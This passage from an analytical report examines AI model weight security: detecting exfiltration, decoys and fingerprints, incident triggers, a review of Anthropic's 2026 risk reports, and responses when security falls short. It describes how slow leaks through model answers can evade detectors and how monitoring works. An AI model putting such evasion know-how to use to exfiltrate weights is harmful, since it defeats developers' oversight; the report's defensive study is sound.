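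The tests have to cover every place that holds a listed file. If the developer would notice 90% of thefts from its customer servers but only 10% from its research cluster, a well-informed thief will choose the research cluster. The safety case should therefore use 10% rather than the 50% average, unless the developer can show that thieves wouldn't know where a theft is more likely to go unnoticed.

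Slow thefts need their own tests because an attacker who hides pieces of the weights in a model's answers can keep each answer within the normal variation between machines. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, therefore combine weak evidence from many answers. They rerun prompts on a trusted server and keep a running score, called an e-process, of how unusual the mismatches are. The score starts at 1. If nothing is wrong, its chance of reaching 100 is at most 1%, however long the monitoring continues. If an attack made the score grow by 1% per answer, it would reach 100 after about 463 answers. The limit on false alarms holds only if normal variation on the monitored server matches that in the trusted traffic used for calibration.

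A thief can respond by leaking the weights even more slowly. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) argues that any detection scheme makes the thief choose between a high risk of being caught and a very slow theft. If the leak takes years, the model may no longer be valuable by the time the thief has it. This delay helps a safety case about marginal risk, provided that open-weight models catch up before the thief has a usable copy.

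### Decoys, fingerprints and outside tips

Decoy files take little effort to add. The developer stores a fake set of weights, with a plausible name and size, beside the real ones and sets an alert for anyone who opens it. Staff have no reason to open it, so false alarms should be rare once the developer has excluded its own backup software from the alert. Decoys work best against outsiders searching an unfamiliar network, since an engineer who knows which file is real will avoid the fake.

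A fingerprint, or forensic watermark, is a hidden pattern in the weights that lets the developer recognise a copy later. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compared fingerprinting with two other defences, making models harder to compress and making the weights harder to find. They judged all three promising, and fingerprinting both effective and cheap. If each site's copy has a different pattern, a match also shows which site the weights were stolen from. But the developer has to be able to examine the suspect model, so a fingerprint is of little use against a state that runs its copy in a closed data centre. The developer should test whether the pattern survives retraining and compression.

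People outside the company often find a break-in first. In 48% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, the first evidence came from outside the organisation. Anthropic, for example, learned of the unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 from an outside tip. It contained the problem within 90 minutes, according to The Next Web, but the access route had been open for several weeks.

A developer can also pay firms to look for stolen weights. Anthropic has contracts with firms that watch public forums and black markets for signs of jailbreaks, and those firms could do this too. They are much more likely to find a criminal selling a copy than a government keeping one secret.

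### Re-check dates and triggers

The safety case needs a fixed deadline for repeating the tests. Anthropic expects to publish a risk report every three to six months, which is a reasonable interval for weight security too. But its February report went out while the filters were off, so reviewers have to rerun the tests and look for routes that nobody included last time, not just reread the argument.

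The developer should keep logs well beyond the usual 90 days, going back at least to the date when the first listed file was created. In the Model A example, the supplier's logs for August 2026 are incomplete. For that month d is close to zero, so the developer can't lower its estimate just because nobody raised an alarm.

Some events should suspend the case before the re-check date. The developer has to choose them in advance, because a company that is about to release a product will find reasons to treat a warning as minor. These triggers would suit Model A:

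| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| An intruder reaches a network that holds a listed file | Suspend the case until an investigation finds good evidence that nobody copied it |
| Someone opens a decoy, and staff cannot explain why within a day | Suspend the case |
| A model outside the company carries Model A's fingerprint | Withdraw the case |
| Logs are missing from a system that stores weights | Set d to zero for that period and recalculate |
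| Staff catch fewer test thefts than the case assumes | Recalculate with the new d |
| The re-check date passes without new tests | Suspend the case |

While the case is suspended, nobody may use it to approve a new release, customer or storage site. A named person decides within a few days whether the existing service continues.

After an alarm, the developer should suspend the safety case without waiting for proof of theft. Suppose that, over a given period, the chance of theft is 2%, the developer would notice 60% of thefts, and the chance of a false alarm is 5% if no theft occurs. The probability of theft after an alarm is then 1.2 ÷ (1.2 + 4.9), or about 20%. The alarm is probably false, but 20% is ten times the limit in Model A's safety case. A developer that suspends the case only when theft seems more likely than not would still be relying on that limit after exceeding it.

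### After a theft

A developer that confirms a theft can still limit what the thief gains. It has to find out which files the intruder took and when, and whether the intruder is still in the network and can steal the next model too. It may need to stop training on the affected machines until it has these answers. It should also review every other safety case that covers the same weights.

Switching off the public service does little by itself. It removes the risk from jailbreaks, but the thief still has a copy, and defenders lose a tool for finding software flaws that the thief could also find. If the stolen model is good at hacking, the developer could instead give more defenders access and warn software makers about the kinds of flaw the model finds. If the model poses a biological risk, the developer could tell health agencies and companies that make synthetic DNA what the model can help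 with. If the weights are on public download sites, takedown requests can at least hinder casual users.

The developer needs to respond quickly because the thief's advantage lasts only until open-weight models catch up. If that takes six months and the developer discovers the theft after 122 days, two-thirds of that time has already passed. A response plan that starts with several weeks of internal discussion would use up most of the remaining two months.

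The people who approved the safety case should hear about the theft the same day, because they may be about to approve something else that depends on it. Cloud partners and evaluators with copies need to know within hours, since the same intruder may be in their networks. The government does too, because it may be able to identify the thief or warn other developers. Delaying a public announcement for a few days has some merit, because an announcement would alert the thief and could prompt others to look for a copy. That reason largely disappears if the weights are already on a download site.

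Legal deadlines, such as New York's 72 hours, are a poor guide to how fast a developer should act. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that reporting duties begin only when a company knows about an incident, so a company that never searches may never have a deadline. Anthropic's search for models that had reached the open internet flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review, and it did not find an incident from January until August. The safety case should therefore set a deadline that runs from when a trigger occurs, and require the developer to tell the government about a serious suspicion before it has confirmed a theft.

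The government also has to be ready to respond when a developer reports a theft. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) used the theft of a powerful model's weights by a foreign actor as one of three scenarios for testing how well the US government could respond. They recommended a hotline whose staff can recognise an AI emergency, response plans with triggers set in advance, a clear division of work between agencies, and regular drills. A developer can run its own drill by announcing that a fingerprinted copy of Model A has appeared on a download site, and timing how long its staff take to reach the person who can suspend the case and the official who needs to know.

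## Reviewing a published case: Anthropic's 2026 risk reports

Anthropic's two 2026 risk reports are the fullest public example of a developer presenting a safety argument and describing its weight security in the same document. The first came out in February. According to The Next Web, the second came out on 14 August and covered events up to 15 July.

In February, Anthropic rated its models' contribution to the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from new weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty. In August, it rated both as low. According to thezvi, Anthropic also raised its February rating for known weapons to low after finding the eleven-month gap in its filters.

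### The argument about known weapons

A reviewer has to reconstruct Anthropic's reasoning, because the reports do not set it out as a diagram or a numbered list. The February argument about known weapons has roughly seven premises.

| | Premise | Main support | If someone steals the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | A non-expert would need a model's help for weeks or months | Expert advice | Still true |
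| K2 | ASL-2 models would help little, even with full access | Trials without safeguards | Still true |
| K3 | ASL-3 models might help significantly with full access | Trials that couldn't rule it out | Still true, and the thief has full access |
| K4 | Classifiers block this help, and effective jailbreaks are rare | Bug bounty, outside testing, web searches | False for the thief |
| K5 | People exempt from the classifiers are unlikely to misuse the model | Vetting, searches for leaked access keys | The thief needs no exemption |
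| K6 | Most attackers would find the weights very hard to steal | Ten security controls | Someone has managed it |
| K7 | A thief is unlikely to make an unguarded copy widely available | Difficulty of theft, and Anthropic's ability to respond | Half of the support is gone |

Anthropic mentions weight security only in K6 and K7, but K4 and K5 depend on it too. K1 makes a theft more serious. Because an attack takes months, Anthropic worries most about jailbreaks that work for nearly any request and leave the model's abilities intact, and stolen weights give an attacker both advantages. Anthropic had expected publicly known jailbreaks of this kind to be available on at most one day in every five to ten, usually with some loss of ability, whereas a thief would have the model at full ability every day.

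K7 relies partly on Anthropic noticing an unguarded copy and shutting it down. This could work against a website that hosts the model, but not against people who have already downloaded the files.

The premises also leave out a thief who sells the weights privately to one group. Anthropic considers attackers who steal the weights themselves and attackers who use a widely available copy. For jailbreaks, by contrast, it considers attackers who buy one on the black market as well as those who find one. One of its eight versions of the threat is redacted, so the full report may cover private sales of weights.

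The February report also lists what Anthropic monitors to check that its assumptions still hold. The seven items include changes in the threat model, new jailbreaks, leaked credentials and differences between cloud platforms. None mentions weight theft. The closest is a periodic check that Anthropic can still provide the protections it has described. Those protections might include weight security, but the item doesn't mention it.

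### The argument about new weapons

The February argument about new weapons is much shorter. Anthropic argues that the threat comes from moderately well-resourced programmes, that Claude Opus 4.6 can't help them substantially, and that its other models are weaker. Anthropic had not extended its classifiers to all the relevant uses, partly because that could hold back useful life sciences research.

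This is an inability argument, so it should still hold if the model's weights are stolen. Some of the evidence is strong. In one trial, experts with PhD-level training wrote protocols for reconstructing a difficult virus. The protocols contained 5.6 critical failures on average, well above the 1.8 Anthropic needed to rule out the dangerous ability. Other results were closer, with Opus 4.6 passing the upper threshold on three of six computational biology tasks.

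Weight security comes up in a note after the test results. Anthropic had removed some dangerous material from the training data, which somewhat reduced the model's abilities, and it thought a sophisticated attacker with the weights could plausibly restore them by fine-tuning. The tests therefore measured a model with gaps in its knowledge that a thief might be able to fill. The section containing the results reports no test of the model after such fine-tuning.

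By August the inability claim was weaker. In June, Anthropic had judged that Claude Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams, and that a determined state might steal the weights to get the model's unrestricted abilities. Anthropic still kept its rating for new weapons at low.

According to thezvi, Anthropic estimated in its August report a 1–10% chance that each threat actor attempts such a weapon, a 1–10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5–20% chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon. The product is between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each actor. Thezvi quotes an overall range of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which is what ten such actors would produce.

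thezvi thinks the chances of an attempt and of use are too low, and points out that the chance of success should depend on how much AI helps. That dependence is also where a theft would change the result. If an unrestricted model doubled each actor's chance of success, the upper figure would rise from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 25. A reviewer would need to know how much of that increase Anthropic expects from stolen weights, and how likely it thinks the theft is.

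### The ten security controls

The security appendix in Anthropic's February report lists ten controls. The last column of the table gives the questions a reviewer would still need to ask.

| Control | Purpose | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Egress bandwidth limits | Make copying terabytes of weights slow and noticeable | What is the cap, and how large is the smallest usable copy? |
| Two-person approval | Stop one person or one stolen account from getting access alone | Can any administrator bypass it? |
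| Approved software only | Stop malware from running on staff devices | What protects the servers? |
| Hardware security keys | Defeat fake login pages | Which accounts work without one? |
| Approved devices only | Keep unknown computers away from systems that hold weights | Does this apply to cloud partners' staff? |
| Cloud storage restrictions | Stop anyone from saving weights outside the protected area | Are all existing copies inside it? |
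| Hourly logins for privileged cloud accounts | Limit how long a stolen session is useful | What can an intruder do in an hour? |
| Separate network zones | Stop an intruder from moving to more sensitive systems | Has a red team tried? |
| Central monitoring | Detect unusual activity | How many test thefts does it catch? |
| Checks on where requests come from | Make stolen credentials useless from outside | What if the intruder is already inside? |

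Hardware keys, approved devices, hourly logins and checks on the source of requests make stolen credentials less useful, which suits a programme meant mainly to stop criminals. Two-person approval, storage restrictions and egress limits do more to restrain an employee who already has access. Anthropic sorts attacks into six categories, including supply chain and physical attacks, but has no category for bribery, extortion or planted employees, as RAND does. Two-person approval should help against those too.

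Anthropic gives much better public evidence for its classifiers than for its weight-security controls. It pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and more than 100 people a month have been trying to find one. The appendix describes the controls and says Anthropic has "attempted to broadly align" its programme with standards such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, but it gives no results from tests in which someone tried to copy the weights. Anthropic may well have run such tests. Publishing one result, with the date and the testers' budget, would strengthen K6 more than an eleventh control would.

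The August list had the same ten controls. The security blogger's commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which six. In February, only two-person approval had a note about redacted text. Anthropic may have found more weaknesses since then, or it may have become more open about the ones it knew. An outside reader can't rule out that the six include two-person approval and the egress limits, the two controls that matter most against an insider.

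Withholding the caveats is reasonable, but the reviewer needs someone independent to confirm that no single route bypasses several controls. For example, if an old storage system is outside both the egress limits and the central monitoring, a thief could take as long as necessary to copy the weights.

Security may have weakened even though the list didn't change, because attackers' tools improved. Anthropic's models became much better at hacking between the two reports and have improved since. The later Mythos 5.1 matches or exceeds Mythos 5 across the company's cyber tests, according to its system card.

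### The attackers left out

The February report describes the excluded attackers in three different ways. The section on weapons leaves out sophisticated insiders and anyone "with nation-state backing". The appendix on protection tiers excludes state programmes only if they specifically target Anthropic, and also excludes about ten non-state groups with comparable resources. The security appendix excludes states with capabilities such as novel chains of zero-days, and doesn't mention the ten groups. The first description excludes a state-backed team that uses known flaws against thousands of companies, but the other two apparently don't. A reviewer should assume the broadest exclusion unless Anthropic says otherwise.

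The August report keeps sophisticated insiders and states with novel zero-day chains out of scope. It admits that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, can stop them, which is more specific than most companies' statements about security. But this admission doesn't make the models any safer, because a thief needs only one developer with a good enough model and poor enough security.

The February summary lists "controls to prevent theft of model weights" among the ASL-3 protections without saying which thieves are outside their scope. Those exclusions appear only in the section on weapons and the appendices. A more complete rating would read "very low but not negligible, not counting theft by states, by about ten groups with similar resources, or by staff who can reach systems that process the weights".

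The exclusion of insiders also fits badly with Anthropic's recommended standard for known weapons, which covers harm by individuals and small teams through theft or use of the product. Anthropic concluded that it met this standard. But an engineer with access to the weights is an individual, and Anthropic doesn't claim that its security programme would stop that engineer. Anthropic could argue that such a person is very unlikely to want a biological weapon, but it would still have to address an angry engineer who has no interest in weapons and publishes the weights.

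### Whether the ratings follow

The February report's sections on weapons and weight security give no probability of theft and no estimate of the risk after one. Neither commentary on the August report mentions such figures. In February, Anthropic wrote only that theft would be very challenging for "the majority of attackers", and that a widely available stolen copy was unlikely. The first claim is about how many attackers would fail, but a safety case depends on whether the most capable ones would succeed. The claim would still be true if 99 criminal groups could not steal the weights and one state could.

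The ratings have no numerical scale, so a reviewer has to supply one. Suppose "very low" means at most a 0.1% chance of a catastrophic attack in a year, and that jailbreaks, misused exemptions and thieves within scope already account for 0.05%. The excluded attackers can add at most another 0.05%. For each row, the table shows the highest chance of a catastrophic attack after a theft that would keep the total within 0.1%, assuming no other row adds risk. All the probabilities are illustrative.

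| Excluded attacker | Yearly chance of theft | Highest acceptable risk after theft |
|---|---|---|
| States | 20% | 0.25% |
| States | 50% | 0.1% |
| Insiders with access | 0.5% | 10% |
| Insiders with access | 2% | 2.5% |

If a state steals the weights, a post-theft risk of 0.25% is plausible. For instance, there might be a 5% chance that the copy reaches a small group and a 5% chance that the group then succeeds. The risk from insiders is harder to dismiss, because an insider who publishes the weights gives them to everyone who wants them, and the risk afterwards could easily exceed 2.5%. In that case the rating holds only if such a leak is very unlikely. The only reason Anthropic gives to think so is its controls, which it says don't cover these insiders.

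The February rating for known weapons therefore doesn't follow from the published premises alone. It could still be right, but to support it Anthropic would have to state and defend two more premises: that states will keep stolen weights to themselves, and that staff with access will almost never leak them.

Anthropic also claimed that the rating would hold for the whole industry if every developer had similar models and practices. That is a much stronger claim about theft, because an attacker who wants an unguarded model could use one stolen from any developer. If five developers each had an independent 2% chance of having their weights stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be 9.6%. With a 20% chance each, it would be 67%.

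*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* considers the risk that criminals hijack a customer's AI agent that is exempt from the filters and use it for weapons work. It argues that if this were practical, people would already be hijacking agents on a large scale to get free computing, and nobody seems to be. The same argument would not fill the gap for weights. They are worth far more, and nobody is known to have stolen them from Anthropic, but a state that copied them would have every reason to hide it, whereas large-scale hijacking would show up in customers' usage.

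### A defence of Anthropic's position

Anthropic has a reasonable answer to much of this. Its threat model for known weapons covers individuals and small groups with limited resources, who can't mount an operation like a state's. The states that could steal the weights probably don't need a model's help to make a known weapon. Anthropic considered a publicly known jailbreak the most likely way for individuals and small groups to get help, and has concentrated its work there. It also disclosed who is out of scope and volunteered that the risk is "not negligible".

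This defence works fairly well for states and known weapons. Even a pessimistic reviewer might accept that a government would guard a stolen copy for the few months before open-weight models catch up. The defence works less well for insiders, because someone with access doesn't need a large budget to leak a file.

The defence fails for new weapons, where the threat is a well-resourced programme. Anthropic cites a US State Department report on arms control as credible evidence that secret programmes exist. A state that runs one may be able to steal the weights and use them itself, so it is both a threat Anthropic is worried about and an attacker its security doesn't cover. In February, Anthropic had a good answer, which was that Opus 4.6 was weak. That answer is much less comfortable for Mythos 5, so Anthropic relies partly on its belief that such states weren't currently prioritizing this.

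A thief could also find a model more capable than Mythos 5. In February, no internal model was more capable than Opus 4.6. By August there was one, "Model 2", which Anthropic used heavily for coding and other work and did not plan to release, as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported. thezvi describes it as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and objects that Anthropic still takes only ASL-3 precautions. Keeping Model 2 internal removes the risk from public jailbreaks, so theft makes up a larger share of the remaining risk.

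New releases also rely on the same security. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, it judged that the model's chemical and biological risk did not exceed that of Mythos 5, so it applied the same ASL-3 protections as for Opus 4.8. Reusing protections saves work and is sensible if they are sufficient, but a single error about weight security would then affect the arguments for several models.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish

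Readers of Anthropic's reports can find which attackers are excluded and work out what the rating doesn't cover. They can't do this with OpenAI's announcements about GPT-6 Astra, which don't name the attackers and omit theft from the argument for release.

Google DeepMind's framework does name attackers, but it sets a standard for the company's models in general. It can't replace an argument that a particular model is safe, with evidence that the company met the standard on a given date.

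### What outside reviewers saw

Outsiders have reviewed parts of both risk reports, mainly those about AI models acting on their own. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covers the February section on automated research and drew on a version that included five passages Anthropic had redacted from the public one. METR also had a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. This access was useful for judging the text, but it is not the same as access to the systems that hold the weights.

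METR had less material for its October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the August report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. The section they reviewed lists weight security among its safeguards, and the internal version may have included some of the redacted caveats. Even so, the reviewers could read only what Anthropic had written about its controls. They expect different terms in future because Anthropic has announced deeper access for independent evaluators.

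The argument about weapons has had less outside scrutiny. According to thezvi, the trust that helps oversee Anthropic could have requested an external review of the August report but had not. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) examined a later model and urged Anthropic to develop new tests with third parties, run more trials with people and conduct independent risk assessments. Such an assessment should cover theft, and the assessor should see the six redacted caveats and try to copy a dummy file. RAND's assessment, reported in December, covered security itself, but Anthropic says RAND had no access to its internal systems.

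## Choosing what to do when security falls short

If an independent assessor managed to copy the dummy file, Anthropic's safety argument would require more security than the company has, a problem other developers probably share. OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly rated at or just below SL3, so both already have this problem with any claim that must hold against attacks by states. A developer can respond by improving its security, narrowing its safety claims, making the weights less dangerous, keeping the model internal, delaying it, or going ahead and disclosing the security gap.

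### Raising security

Better security is the obvious answer when the gap is small and specific. If the assessor got in through a research cluster, the company may only have to move or delete a few files. Going from SL3 to SL4 is much harder, but a company doesn't have to do it everywhere at once. *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes "differential" security, which holds internal models riskier than the company's best public model to a stronger standard that stops at least OC4 attackers. The company could try the stricter rules on a few teams first. The essay also says that Anthropic is already partway to SL4. Its rule that only approved software may run is an SL4 measure, and its egress limits come close, although SL4 requires hardware to enforce them.

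The main drawback of tighter security is slower research. Brundage considers the expense of new staff and equipment a smaller drawback than the delays that arise, for example, when fewer people can work with a model or spot problems in it. He gives no measured figure for the slowdown. He uses 50% as a hypothetical example of a slowdown no company could accept, and thinks most single measures would slow research far less.

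How long a company can keep its lead depends partly on how much security slows its research. If the company is L months ahead of its nearest rival and security slows its research by a fraction f, the lead lasts L ÷ f months. Brundage thought no company was more than a few months ahead. A three-month lead would last 30 months with a 10% slowdown, but only six months with a 50% slowdown.

Security teams also have limited time. Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky says the push to meet ASL-3 increased the company's capacity for security work, which he thinks was good. It also concentrated effort on weights, and especially on egress limits, which he considers a mixed result because that effort could have gone into broader protection.

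### Narrowing the claim

A developer can also limit its security claim to the attackers it can stop. The developer can do this in a day at almost no cost, but it doesn't reduce the risk. The people approving the model then have to judge the risk from the excluded attackers some other way.

Narrowing the claim to fewer attackers is reasonable when there is separate evidence about the excluded attackers, such as a good argument that a state would keep stolen weights to itself. It is also easy to abuse. The developer of Model A estimated a 1% to 4% chance of theft or leak by anyone up to OC3, and the risk formula allowed at most 2.5%. Excluding staff would lower the range to about 0.6% to 2.5%, so the claim would just pass. But an employee publishing the weights is one of the more likely ways for a small group to get them, so the new claim would omit much of the risk the original was meant to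 cover.

It would be more honest to keep the attackers in the argument and state a higher risk. If the chance of theft is 4%, the developer can still claim that Model A adds at most 13 in 10,000 to the probability of an attack. Whoever set the limit at 10 in 10,000 then has to decide whether 13 in 10,000 is acceptable.

### Removing dangerous knowledge from the weights

If a developer can't make theft less likely, it can try to make the stolen model less useful. For Model A, misuse of the service already takes up half of the limit, so theft may add at most 5 in 10,000. With a 4% chance of theft, the risk after a theft would have to fall from 2% to 1.25%.

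Moonshot AI tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. It expected anyone to be able to download the weights, so it was in the same position as a developer planning for certain theft. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws as training continued. The company traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and learns from the results. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

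Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. The test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual defences switched on. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run arbitrary code. The version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81%. The older Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model, had solved 85.7%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

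The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but reversed only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3. The model still produced a working exploit about four times out of five, which is often enough to be useful to a criminal. The released model also matched Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, although neither completed the hardest simulated network. Moonshot's stated aim was also modest. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company as wanting to avoid releasing weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

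The effect was probably small partly because the removal came late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training, so K3.1 Pro probably kept what K3 had learned about security. Hacking skills also overlap heavily with ordinary programming skills, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

### Research on filtering training data

Filtering seems to work better when it happens before pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage. If a model never learns something, a thief has to teach it that knowledge, which takes more work than removing a refusal.

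*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) calls strict filtering before pretraining the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far. It cites O'Brien and colleagues, who found that undoing the filtering of a language model took up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, or 305 million tokens. In the paper's own experiments, removing viral proteins from the training data of protein language models made them worse specifically at tasks involving viral proteins. The effect was stronger in larger models.

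Active suppression may add to the protection from filtering. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. They filtered medical text out of the training data and interrupted normal training with steps that pushed the model away from medical knowledge. For a one-billion-parameter model, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text to restore the knowledge as after filtering alone.

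These results are impressive compared with refusal training, but training on this scale costs little. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so training a model with 6.9 billion parameters on 305 million tokens would take one modern chip about nine hours. If a model 100 times larger needed the same number of tokens, training would take around 900 chip-hours, or less than $3,000 at $3 an hour. If suppression multiplied this cost by 20, it would come to about $50,000. That is too much for the novice with $30,000 in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, but well within the $1 million budget of an OC3 operation.

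The attacker also needs the material that was filtered out. Public writing about hacking is easy to find, while unpublished laboratory data may be very hard to get. Only one person has to restore the model, because the restored copy can spread as easily as the original. Filtering therefore helps most against a thief who keeps the weights private and lacks the skill or data to restore them.

Legitimate users also lose useful knowledge when developers filter training data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) proposes filtering individual tokens rather than whole documents, because unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents and discarding those documents wastes good data. Even with perfect filtering, a vaccine researcher or a network defender might need the knowledge that the developer removed.

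A developer could train a filtered model for the public and an unfiltered one for vetted experts. This leaves fewer dangerous files to protect, but the unfiltered files still need full security. So do unfiltered versions trained for comparison. Unless Moonshot has deleted the version that scored 90.5%, a thief could steal it instead of the filtered one.

To use filtering in a safety case, the developer has to retrain the filtered model as a thief would and show that the risk after theft falls far enough. A lower score before retraining isn't sufficient.

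### Keeping the model internal

A company that doesn't release a model has no public users to jailbreak it, but thieves could still steal it. In the first example of the total-risk formula, withholding the model lowers the risk only from 0.296% to 0.2%, assuming that the company's staff and agents cause no harm with it.

Keeping the model internal may also make theft more likely. Outsiders can't buy access to it or distil it from its answers, and it may be well ahead of any model on sale, so anyone who wants its abilities has more reason to steal the weights. If the chance of theft rose from 4% to about 6%, the internal model would be as risky as the released one. *Closing the AI Security Gap* adds that some internal models have access to the systems that train other models.

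On the other hand, an internal model can be easier to guard. The company doesn't have to send copies to several cloud partners, and it can set a low egress limit because it isn't sending answers to millions of customers. Cancelling a release may therefore reduce the chance of theft, but only if the company makes these changes instead of leaving the weights on the same machines with the same permissions.

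### Delaying or not training

Delaying training is the only complete protection against theft, because it leaves no weights to steal. Delaying release is much weaker because the weights are already on the company's servers. If a finished model turns out to be too dangerous to keep under the company's existing security, the company can still delete the weights, but this wastes the money spent on training and doesn't help if someone has already copied them.

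The length of the delay depends on what is missing. A company loses little by waiting six weeks for an overdue audit. Waiting for SL5 could take years, and a rival with worse security might train a similar model in the meantime. The delay would then have reduced the risk from one company's weights but not the chance that somebody steals a model of that kind.

This objection is weaker for a company with a long lead, since nobody else has an equivalent model to steal. It is also weaker if the other developers agree to wait. A developer that cites competition as its reason for not waiting should say which rival it means and how far behind that rival is.

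### Proceeding and disclosing the gap

The last option is to go ahead and say publicly that security isn't good enough. Anthropic (2026), whose risk reports have to address such gaps, hopes the publicity will lead to better policy.

Disclosure gives governments, customers and rivals information they can act on, but it doesn't lower the risk, and the people who bear that risk have usually not agreed to it. A safety case has to show that the risk is acceptable, while a risk report, as Karnofsky describes it, sets out the current risk, whatever it is. The existence of a risk report is therefore not evidence that a model is safe.

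In a useful disclosure, the company names the attackers it can't stop, the files they could take and the harm that might follow. A statement like "Security is an ongoing challenge" includes none of this. Naming a class of attackers is unlikely to help them, since a capable state can probably work out for itself that it is in that class.

### Whether SL5 is possible

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Sella Nevo, who worked on that study, thinks the government should start now. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a two- to three-year national programme, led from the White House, to develop the necessary hardware, software, staff vetting and buildings, so that SL5 is available if the country needs it. Nevo argues that developing SL5 doesn't slow AI development, because nobody has to use it straight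 away.

The programme would begin with small secure facilities that can run models but not train them. These could also house a model found to be dangerous only after training. Full-scale data centres would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. Every quarter, intelligence and military agencies would attack important AI systems with zero-days, physical break-ins and insiders' passwords. These tests would provide evidence that companies can't buy about OC5 attackers.

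Nevo doesn't expect companies to do this alone. A company bears only part of the harm from a theft, and one that spends heavily on security may fall behind rivals that don't. He also argues that companies' published commitments don't amount to a plan for robust security. Other critics agree, and add that a company can't wait until it needs SL5 to start working toward it, because getting there takes at least a couple of years. They also say that outsiders can't easily check a company's security, so even a company that did the work would struggle to convince its rivals that it hadn't cut corners.

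Brundage does not think defence against states is hopeless. He would give up on protecting most research secrets, which can be stated in a sentence or two, and concentrate on protecting the weights of the few most important models. Developers could set the balance between security and convenience separately for each model. He also wants governments and companies to share the cost, for instance by funding confidential computing and publishing secure designs for the software through which staff use a model. He compares model weights to nuclear weapons, which governments have kept both secure and ready for use at great expense. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because models are in constant use, while nuclear weapons only have to be kept ready.

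RAND, Nevo and Brundage disagree less than they seem to. None of them thinks that a company can reach SL5 alone today or that this will always be impossible. A safety case for a current model therefore can't rely on SL5, but a developer planning a model for 2029 could still make SL5 possible by ordering the right chips and buildings now.

### The dispute over unilateral commitments

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments on future security. It gave the difficulty of SL5, slow government action and unclear test results as reasons. Anthropic had found that even when a model passed most of the quick biology tests, the company could not show that the risk was high, which made it hard to persuade others to act. Anthropic could have kept the commitments by defining the higher standards to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

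Karnofsky defends the change. He says Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable probability that within two years the company would have models that required protection against states. He saw no way to provide that protection in time without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the company's work so much that the effect would be similar. He doesn't think a pause by Anthropic alone would be wise in the current political climate, because rivals would treat it as an opportunity and the public might see it as alarmism. He prefers goals that are ambitious but achievable. He also argues that reporting risks honestly is easier when a bad finding doesn't automatically stop the company.

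Critics reply that people had understood the old policy as a promise to pause, and that some employees had described it that way. They argue that a commitment means little if a company can drop it once it becomes hard to keep. They also object to treating political will as outside Anthropic's control, since a leading developer can influence it by saying clearly that a pause is possible and desirable. They add that a careful company may soon become less careful if it matches the speed of reckless competitors.

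Karnofsky is right that if a finding of inadequate security would halt the company, the people writing the safety case are under pressure to decide that the model needs less security. But without that consequence, the company has less reason to fix the problem. A developer can reduce both difficulties by having someone independent judge the gap between the security it has and the security it needs, and by deciding before training how it will respond to gaps of different sizes. For example, it might run extra tests if the gap is small and halt only if it is large.

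### The case against restricting weights

Gomes argues that restricting access to weights is the wrong strategy unless people have a supervised alternative. Only 39 countries have public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer the chips that AI needs, so many governments need open-weight models to avoid relying on foreign companies. Gomes expects restrictions to push people towards unapproved tools and smuggled chips, which get less oversight. As evidence, he cites a US case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips. He proposes controlling the hardware instead, with chips that can prove what they are running and limits on large jobs that don't provide such proof.

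Moonshot makes a related argument for open weights, saying they let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that seldom get a security review. The company also thinks abilities should spread gradually.

These are serious arguments for publishing some models, but they don't make theft harmless. A developer that publishes weights can make the model safer first and warn defenders, while a thief does neither and may keep the model private. Most chips in use also lack the hardware controls, so a thief could run the weights without them. Gomes acknowledges this problem with older hardware.

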